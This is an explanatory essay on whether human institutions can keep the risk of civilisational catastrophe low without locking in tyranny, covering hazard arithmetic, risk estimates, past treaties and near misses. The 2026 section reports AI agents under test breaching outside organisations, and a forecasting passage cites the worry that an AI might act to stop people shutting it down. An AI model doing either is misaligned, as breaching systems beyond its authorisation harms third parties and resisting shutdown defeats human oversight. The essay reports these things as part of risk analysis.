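# Can human institutions keep the risk of catastrophe low without causing a crackdown?

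## What does "avoiding catastrophe with high probability" mean?

Writers on humanity's long-term future disagree about whether human institutions can keep the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster small for a very long time. Some hold that careful regulation, treaties and research could do it. Others expect ordinary institutions to fail eventually, or fear that control strict enough to prevent failure would end in a tyranny nobody could remove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) raised both worries in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He warned that humanity might discover an easy means of mass destruction before it has the coordination and surveillance to contain it, but granted in a footnote that monitoring the entire world population would, without adequate safeguards, create "its own very significant existential risks".

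Whether institutions can avoid catastrophe "with high probability" depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and on how long the probability has to hold.

### What counts as a catastrophe

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes a threshold for the severe worldwide damage that counts as a global catastrophe: the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At today's population, the first would mean roughly 1.2 billion deaths. Nothing in the twentieth century came near it, and the two world wars and the Spanish flu barely show on a graph of world population. Bostrom wanted the threshold to be a loss bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thought a loss well short of extinction would be bad enough.

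An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Bostrom lists four kinds, the first of which is extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have attained. In flawed realisation, it attains that technology, but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and can't be repaired. In subsequent ruination, it makes a good start but later goes irreversibly wrong. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one. A tyranny from which humanity could never recover could be existential even if few people died.

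An inescapable tyranny can count as a catastrophe alongside extinction, even if humanity survives under it for a long time. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the loss came when the regime became inescapable, because after that only the date and manner of humanity's end were undecided.

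A temporary tyranny lacks this feature. It may be monstrous, and if it kills enough people it is a global catastrophe, but humanity still has a future after it. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) makes a similar distinction for individuals, classing a lifetime prison sentence with death as a "terminal" outcome, as opposed to harms from which a person can recover.

A regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping is hard to classify. If a catastrophe requires potential to be lost for good, nobody living under the regime can say whether one has happened, because that depends on whether their descendants escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore suggested defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If a free future is worth 100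 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the regime leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape, then its arrival cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If that chance later disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that will almost certainly fall within thirty years removes very little expected value.

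Philosophers have not settled on one definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the options, including whether to judge the loss before or after the event and whether to measure it in expected value or in potential. The choice makes no difference for most examples, but it matters for tyranny, because a government deciding on emergency powers can only know the odds of ending them later.

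This sort of permanence is called lock-in, meaning that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes almost impossible to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that values, institutions and the division of resources could all lock in this century. Bostrom suggested that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains could make a regime impossible to overthrow.

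A crackdown is a sharp extension of surveillance, prohibition and coercion that a government justifies by pointing to a danger. Bostrom described an extreme one in a world where anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The authorities confiscate window panes, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. Such a crackdown would be dreadful, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent. Much of the dispute is about how often crackdowns become permanent.

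A human-guided civilisation is one in which people and their institutions, rather than machines, still make the main decisions. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader definition, which suits a study of the next billion years. It counts as "human" any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, even one led by machines that people built. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Toby Ord observed that chimpanzees, though intelligent, live at the mercy of humans, and wondered whether people could stay in control of their own future once AI outperformed them at almost every task.

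Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so a handover to machines is not by definition an existential catastrophe. He thinks some successors to our species might be a great improvement, but he does count a future run by machines without any conscious experience as a catastrophe. So "civilisation will survive" and "people will go on running it" are separate predictions, and evidence for the first may not support the second.

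### How risk accumulates

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard per century is *r*, the chance of getting through one century is 1 − *r*. If the hazard stays constant, each further century multiplies that chance by the same factor, so the chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose *r* is one in six, the figure *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives for existential risk over the coming century. Humanity would then have an 83 per cent chance of surviving one century. If the risk stayed at that level, which Ord does not claim it will, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16 per cent, since (5/6)¹⁰ is about 0.16.

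The same formula gives the highest hazard that a survival target allows. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰ must equal 0.9, which makes *r* about 0.01 per cent per century, or one in 9,500. That is more than 1,500 times lower than one in six. A thousand centuries is a plausible timespan to consider, since our species has already existed for about twice as long.

| Period | Survival at one in six per century | Survival at 1% per century | Constant hazard per century that gives 90% survival |
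|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 100 years | 83% | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 16% | 90% | 1% |
| 100,000 years | practically nil | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| 1 million years | practically nil | practically nil | 0.001% |

An unrecoverable tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so *r* has to include the risk of one. A policy that lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point and raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by the same amount doesn't change any number in the table.

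The formula also assumes that the hazard is known, but nobody knows it. Suppose "one in six" reflects an even chance that the true hazard is one in three per century and an even chance that it is zero. The chance of surviving the first century is still 83 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 51 per cent instead of 16, because there is an even chance that there was never any danger. The distant future is therefore harder to predict from a single figure for this century than the formula suggests.

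Ignorance also makes it hard to claim that a hazard is very low. Bostrom treats probability here as the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the present evidence, and such an observer must allow for mistakes in the analysis. Suppose a study estimates a hazard at 0.01 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the study is seriously flawed, in which case the hazard would be 5 per cent. The possible flaw contributes 0.05 per cent, five times the study's own estimate. A claim that institutions have reduced the hazard to one in 10,000 therefore implies that the reasoning behind the claim is very unlikely to be wrong.

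Ord's term for the goal is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The requirement that risk stays low matters most. *what is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible), reproduces his arithmetic. A steady risk of 1 per cent per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, only 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent, however many centuries passed, because the risks (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) would never add up to more than 10 per cent.

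As the post points out, the hazard does not have to keep falling if it starts low enough. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. Either way, existential security means that the total risk over the whole future is low, so a single safe century does not establish it.

### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, while transition risk comes from taking a particular step. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to build AI far more capable than people, illustrates the difference with a patient who has severe heart disease. If the patient leaves the disease alone, the chance of a fatal heart attack on any given day is small, but it adds up over time. Bypass surgery carries a much larger chance of death than any single day of waiting,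 but the patient faces it only once.

Background risks and transition risks call for different attitudes to time. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk* calls them "state risks" and "step risks". According to the entry, there is always some reason to end a background risk as soon as possible, since every year of exposure adds to it, but there is no general reason to hurry or delay a transition. The entry also concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural dangers such as asteroids tend to be background risks and man-made ones tend to be transitions. That conclusion seems too quick, since nuclear arsenals are man-made and remain dangerous for as long as they exist.

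A transition adds one factor to the survival calculation. If a step carries a chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is now the hazard per century after the step. Suppose the background hazard is 1 per cent per century, and a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe on arrival but would afterwards lower the hazard to 0.01 per cent. Over one century, declining the technology is safer, with a 99 per cent chance of survival compared with 95 per cent for accepting it. Over 100 centuries, the chance of survival is 37 per cent with declining and 94 per cent with accepting. Accepting becomes safer after about five centuries. These numbers are invented, but two people could agree on all of them and still give opposite advice because they are considering different periods.

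### A decade, a century, a million years

A small annual risk becomes large if it continues for long enough. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year in order to discount future benefits. That amounts to about 1 per cent over a decade, which might reasonably be called low, but 9.5 per cent over a century, as Bostrom points out. Extinction becomes practically certain over a million years, which is roughly how long humanity would have left if it lasted as long as a typical species, as Ord told Fitch.

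The institutions under discussion also depend on the time horizon. Over ten years, the question is about existing governments and treaties, and weapons that mostly exist already. Over a century, it also covers technologies that nobody has built. Baum and colleagues expect that within a million years our descendants will probably have become a different species through genetic drift alone, and they doubt that anything like present civilisation could persist into the distant future. Nobody has any experience of the human institutions that would have to keep the hazard below 0.001 per cent per century for that long.

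The period a person has in mind often depends on whose interests they count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. For the interests of those now alive, the next several decades matter most. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, nearly all of whom would live in the far future. An extinction risk of 1 per cent per century is a minor threat to someone who expects to live another forty years, but it makes extinction almost certain over the next hundred thousand years.

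People who argue about this do not always say which of these they mean. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for instance, is that continued technological development will "at some point" make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger, but he sets no date. A critic may reply that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and present institutions may deserve some of the credit. But only states can afford to build nuclear weapons, so we can learn very little from that record about a weapon that anyone could make at home.

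## How large is the risk under present institutions?

Nobody has statistics on the end of civilisation, so every estimate of the hazard rate rests partly on judgement. The two most cited sets of figures come from Ord's book and a 2022 forecasting tournament. Both are several years old, and the people behind them have published newer views.

### Ord's one in six

Ord reached his total of one in six by estimating each danger separately. He gave one chance in ten to unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values), which is more than half of the total. His estimates were one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He added one in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen yet and one in 50 for a mixed group that includes inescapable dystopias. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes came to about one in 10,000 altogether.

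For AI, Ord started from what he took to be researchers' general view, that machines have roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI then implies a chance of about one in five that such machines, if built, would cause one. He rejected the sceptic's method of starting from a tiny probability, as people often do with unprecedented events, and raising it only on hard evidence. He accepted that the two approaches would converge given plenty of evidence, but there was little, so the estimate depended heavily on the starting point.

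Ord warned that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If they all erred in the same direction, his total of one in six could be as low as 6 per cent or nearly 50 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, suggested that this range was too narrow and that some of the estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Readers sometimes take one in six for the chance of extinction, as the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) does, but Ord's total also includes collapses and tyrannies from which humanity never recovers.

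Ord's estimate of one in six allows for the possibility that humanity will start to take these dangers much more seriously, so it isn't quite an estimate of the risk under present institutions. He wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his main risk estimates had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said there was an even chance that AI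 capable of taking over the world would arrive by 2038. He thought it might take much longer, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Bridget Williams, the participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general, and 89 "superforecasters", who had a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

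Over four stages, the participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. They had to write out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so for distant dates the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar reports that the best scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. They may have had better judgement in general, but superforecasters are a small social group and their advantage came from predicting one another.

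In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a slightly lower threshold than Bostrom's. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

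The experts' median estimate was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about six times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the experts expected nearly a third of catastrophes to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected about a ninth to. Much of the disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would kill everyone, rather than whether one would happen.

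Experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. More worried participants replied that a system might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, and that it would only have to succeed once.

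*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

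Both groups' estimates are open to doubt. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody has tested the superforecasters' accuracy over eighty years. The wording of a question can also change the answers greatly. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave different examples. One of the institute's staff thought that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this, but the survey did not test them.

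Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts on AI are little reason to think they are also right about extinction.

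The Forecasting Research Institute's newest estimates, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a different panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel considered the same kind of catastrophe, but gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2 per cent. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15 per cent for one from any cause. These estimates are conditional and come from different people, so they do not show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022.

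| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% |
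| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 15% |

Only Ord's figure includes lasting tyranny. The institute's questions define catastrophe and extinction by the number of deaths, so a permanent world dictatorship that killed few people would not count as either. The 2026 panel considered democracy separately. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. But people can sometimes remove an authoritarian government, so this is not an estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny.

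The lowest estimate in the table, the superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, is equivalent to about 1.3 per cent per century. That is still more than a hundred times the constant hazard that would give humanity a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 centuries. Someone who accepts this estimate can be fairly relaxed about this century, but cannot expect humanity to last that long unless the hazard falls.

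### Why survival so far proves little

Humanity's survival so far is good evidence that the risk from natural hazards is low, but it is weaker evidence against these estimates of the risk from human-made threats. Our species has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each of them, the odds of surviving this long would be about one in 500 million. But nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century, and engineered pandemics and advanced AI are newer still. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

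Survival is also weak evidence because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Philosophers call this the observer selection effect. If each of a thousand planets like Earth had an even chance of destroying itself within a century of inventing some weapon, about 500 would survive, and historians on all of them would find that their species had never died out. Historians on a thousand safe planets would find the same. On this argument, a historian who didn't know which group her planet belonged to could not tell from its survival.

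The selection effect is much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose the weapon would kill only a tenth of a planet's population. On the dangerous planets, about 53 per cent of the people alive at the end of the century will have no such disaster in their past, compared with 100 per cent on the safe planets. If our historian began by thinking the two groups equally likely, a clean record should reduce her confidence that she lives on a dangerous planet from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. Without any selection effect it would fall to 33 per cent, so the effect barely weakens the evidence. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence of a lower risk, though not much.

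Some philosophers doubt that the selection effect cancels the evidence from survival, even for extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and is still alive after they all fire. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival suggests that the danger was not overwhelming. But the period is too short to tell whether the annual risk was very small or moderate.

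Near misses and smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them, so historians can study false alarms and laboratory accidents even though they cannot study extinctions. It is harder to turn the count into a probability. If there had been 20 nuclear alarms, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the total risk would have been 18 per cent. If the chance each time had been 10 per cent, the total would have been 88 per cent. Once governments release the files, the archives can show how many alarms there were but not how close each one came to war, although what stopped each alarm gives some indication.

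### Nuclear and biological weapons

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack had fed its data into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations within minutes and called off the alert because none had detected any missiles.

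The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, at a command centre near Moscow. A new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov later said that at the time he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

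In Colorado a safeguard worked as intended, because the officers could check the display against independent sensors. Near Moscow the outcome depended much more on one man's judgement, and a more obedient officer might have reported an attack. War would still not have been certain, because his superiors would have had to believe the report, and Soviet ground radars would have shown nothing. But tension between the two countries was high, and his superiors would have had only minutes to decide.

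A nuclear war would more likely be a global catastrophe than an existential one. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, but the chance of extinction from the same cause at only 0.07 per cent. Ord also said in 2024 that there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, although he expected those arsenals to grow.

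The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union from doing so. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on such weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a weapons programme but learned its scale only when a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

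The Soviet Union, one of the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it for well over a decade, and the treaty provided no way to detect this. The violation did not lead to a global catastrophe, but that seems to be mainly because Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own not to start a biological war, rather than because of the convention. A small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would not share those reasons.

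### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Institutions have also had some successes. In 1967, when smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The United States and the Soviet Union both took part despite the Cold War. Where vaccinating a whole population proved too difficult, teams searched for cases and vaccinated everyone around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force in the final stages, but the campaign left no permanent system of coercion behind.

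Eradicating smallpox did not end the danger from the virus. In 1978 it infected and killed a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The Soviet Union had first proposed the eradication campaign, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the country went on to produce smallpox by the tonne as a weapon.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members agreed to cut production on a fixed schedule and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Rich members later paid for poorer ones to make the change. Every country eventually joined, production of the chemicals fell by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

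There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could discover the violation without inspecting every factory because the gas had spread through the atmosphere, where monitoring stations could measure it.

The efforts to eradicate smallpox and ban CFCs had advantages that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Smallpox causes a distinctive rash and infects only humans, so a team could find the remaining cases and know when it had finished, whereas a secret weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Countries and companies also had little to gain by cheating. A country that neglected smallpox put its own people at risk, and manufacturers had less reason to resist a ban on CFCs once they had substitutes.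 But a government that secretly keeps a biological weapon may hope to gain a military advantage over those that comply.

There was also time to correct mistakes. Vaccinators who missed an outbreak could return to it, and several years of illegal emissions only delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. These successes are good evidence that institutions can manage dangers that develop slowly and allow for some failures, but much weaker evidence that they can manage a weapon that could cause a catastrophe if used once.

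Covid-19 tested institutions against a faster danger, with mixed results. Ord had expected a visible threat to unite people, but found that it did so for only a few months before the response split along existing political lines. He had also thought highly of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control, but concluded that they had not lived up to their reputations. Scientists, however, produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. Many people who work on biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on defence against future pandemics, followed by neglect. In Ord's view, the burst never came, and spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States.

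### AI tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) got into the systems of real organisations while two leading laboratories were testing the agents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations, the earliest in April, during tests it had configured wrongly. Both companies published their findings and paused some of their work, and none of the breaches came close to a global catastrophe. But the safeguards failed even though both companies were well funded, employed safety specialists and were deliberately testing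 for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's disclosure also came at least three months after the first breach. Protecting the ozone layer allowed for delays of years, but an AI system capable of irreversible damage might leave no time for a correction.

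## Can the risk fall and stay low?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that humanity has a lasting chance of survival only if the hazard falls fast enough that its total over all future periods is finite. If that total is *X*, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e raised to the power −*X*. A total of 0.1 gives a 90 per cent chance, and a total of 1 gives 37 per cent. A constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

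A risk of catastrophe that falls for ever may still fall too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent this century, 1/2 per cent the next, 1/3 per cent the one after, and so on. These risks add up without limit, which makes catastrophe certain eventually, but the total grows so slowly that humanity would still have an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries. If the risk started at 20 per cent and fell in the same way, that chance would be about 5 per cent. So the starting level can matter a great deal in practice, even though catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases.

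Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural hazards out of their calculation. An asteroid or something similar would presumably wipe out humanity eventually, but they cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from all natural hazards combined is less than one in 870,000 per year.

### Why a high risk now implies a short future

People who think the present risk is high often also think that humanity could have a vast future. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that these beliefs are in tension. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe, and nothing of value happens after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The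 future is worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of catastrophe this century falls by *fr*. Avoiding catastrophe saves this century and everything after it, which is worth *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century whether the hazard is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher hazard means more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and these effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

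Thorstad tries several ways to escape this result, but none produces an astronomical value. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than any real policy could promise, is worth about 0.56*v*. A 90 per cent cut in every century is worth 45*v*.

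The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 160*v*, or 1,600 times as much as in the simple model. Nearly all of that value comes from the better chance of reaching the safe period, which would be worth about 10,000 centuries. The table gives Thorstad's results for the same reduction under other assumptions.

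| Hazard per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

So the dangerous period has to be short as well as temporary. If it lasted ten centuries, humanity would have only an 11 per cent chance of getting through it.

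Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, but his model also bears on whether institutions can succeed. Someone who puts the present risk at 20 per cent and expects a long future must believe that the risk will fall about 2,000-fold within a few centuries. But the usual reason for thinking the risk is high is the destructive power of new technology, and Thorstad points out that this suggests the risk will rise, since later technology will presumably be more powerful still.

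Reducing risk can be worthwhile even if the hazard will probably never fall. If there is a one in ten chance of a two-century time of perils, and otherwise the hazard stays at 20 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth about 16*v* on average. On those odds, though, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the hazard never falls and humanity dies out fairly soon. To be confident that humanity will survive, we need a reason to think that the hazard will fall.

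### Wisdom and better institutions

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the time of perils in the 1990s, thought humanity was in trouble because it had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord agrees. He compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire prudence and patience, and thinks humanity as a whole could acquire them even if the average person did not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks.

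Thorstad finds these hopes too vague to support a 2,000-fold fall in risk. His most concrete objection is that unity among countries would not increase their concern enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population bears about a twentieth of the loss from a global disaster, so if all countries acted as one, they would give the danger at most twenty times the weight that this country gives it now. Only India and China have that large a share, so the factor is higher for other countries. It would be nearer 25 for the United States and over 50 for Russia, but both are far below 2,000, even if risk fell in proportion to concern.

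The risk might fall by more than that, because disunity causes some of it. States build nuclear arsenals largely because they fear one another, and if they stopped being rivals they would lose the reason to keep them. Unity could therefore remove some risks altogether, whereas Thorstad's calculation measures only how much more the world would care about reducing them. This argument is weaker for laboratory accidents and for small groups that want to kill as many people as possible, since those dangers would remain even if governments were at perfect peace.

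Thorstad also considers whether governments could become more patient. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and others have held citizens' assemblies. He accepts that such reforms have increased attention to climate change, but doubts they could persuade an impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the distant future. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

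Institutions can also get worse again. Suppose they reduce the risk to 0.01 per cent per century, but in one century out of a hundred they break down and it returns to 20 per cent. The average is then 0.21 per cent per century, about twenty times the intended level. Almost all of that risk comes from the breakdowns, so improving institutions further in the good centuries would barely reduce it.

### Settling space

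Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to spread into space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that this is humanity's only hope of long-term survival. A disaster on one planet would then leave people alive on others. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But on Ord's figures, natural hazards make up only a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad thinks an AI system capable of controlling all life on Earth could probably deal with some colonists on Mars too, and that the makers of a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would probably manage to spread it to the nearest settlements. Settlements light years apart might have years of warning, but he expects it will take many millennia to establish them.

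In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) suspects that new dangers are appearing so fast that humanity needs "a real game-changer". Space settlement could be one if the settlements were truly independent. If there were ten, each with a 20 per cent chance of perishing per century, the chance of all ten perishing in the same century would be about one in ten million. If their number kept growing, that chance would shrink fast enough for the sum of the risks over all future centuries to stay finite. People would not have to become wiser, because the survivors could resettle any settlements that were lost.

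This depends heavily on the settlements' risks being independent. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that reached every settlement, such as a war between them, adding settlements could not reduce the risk below 0.1 per cent per century. Some writers think expansion into space would make such wars more likely.

The other problem with settling space is timing. If it took 20 centuries to found distant, self-sufficient settlements, and the hazard was 20 per cent per century until then, humanity would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long. At 1 per cent per century, it would have an 82 per cent chance. So settling space could make a fairly safe civilisation last far longer, but it would probably come too late for one in as much danger as the pessimists believe.

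### Wealth that buys safety

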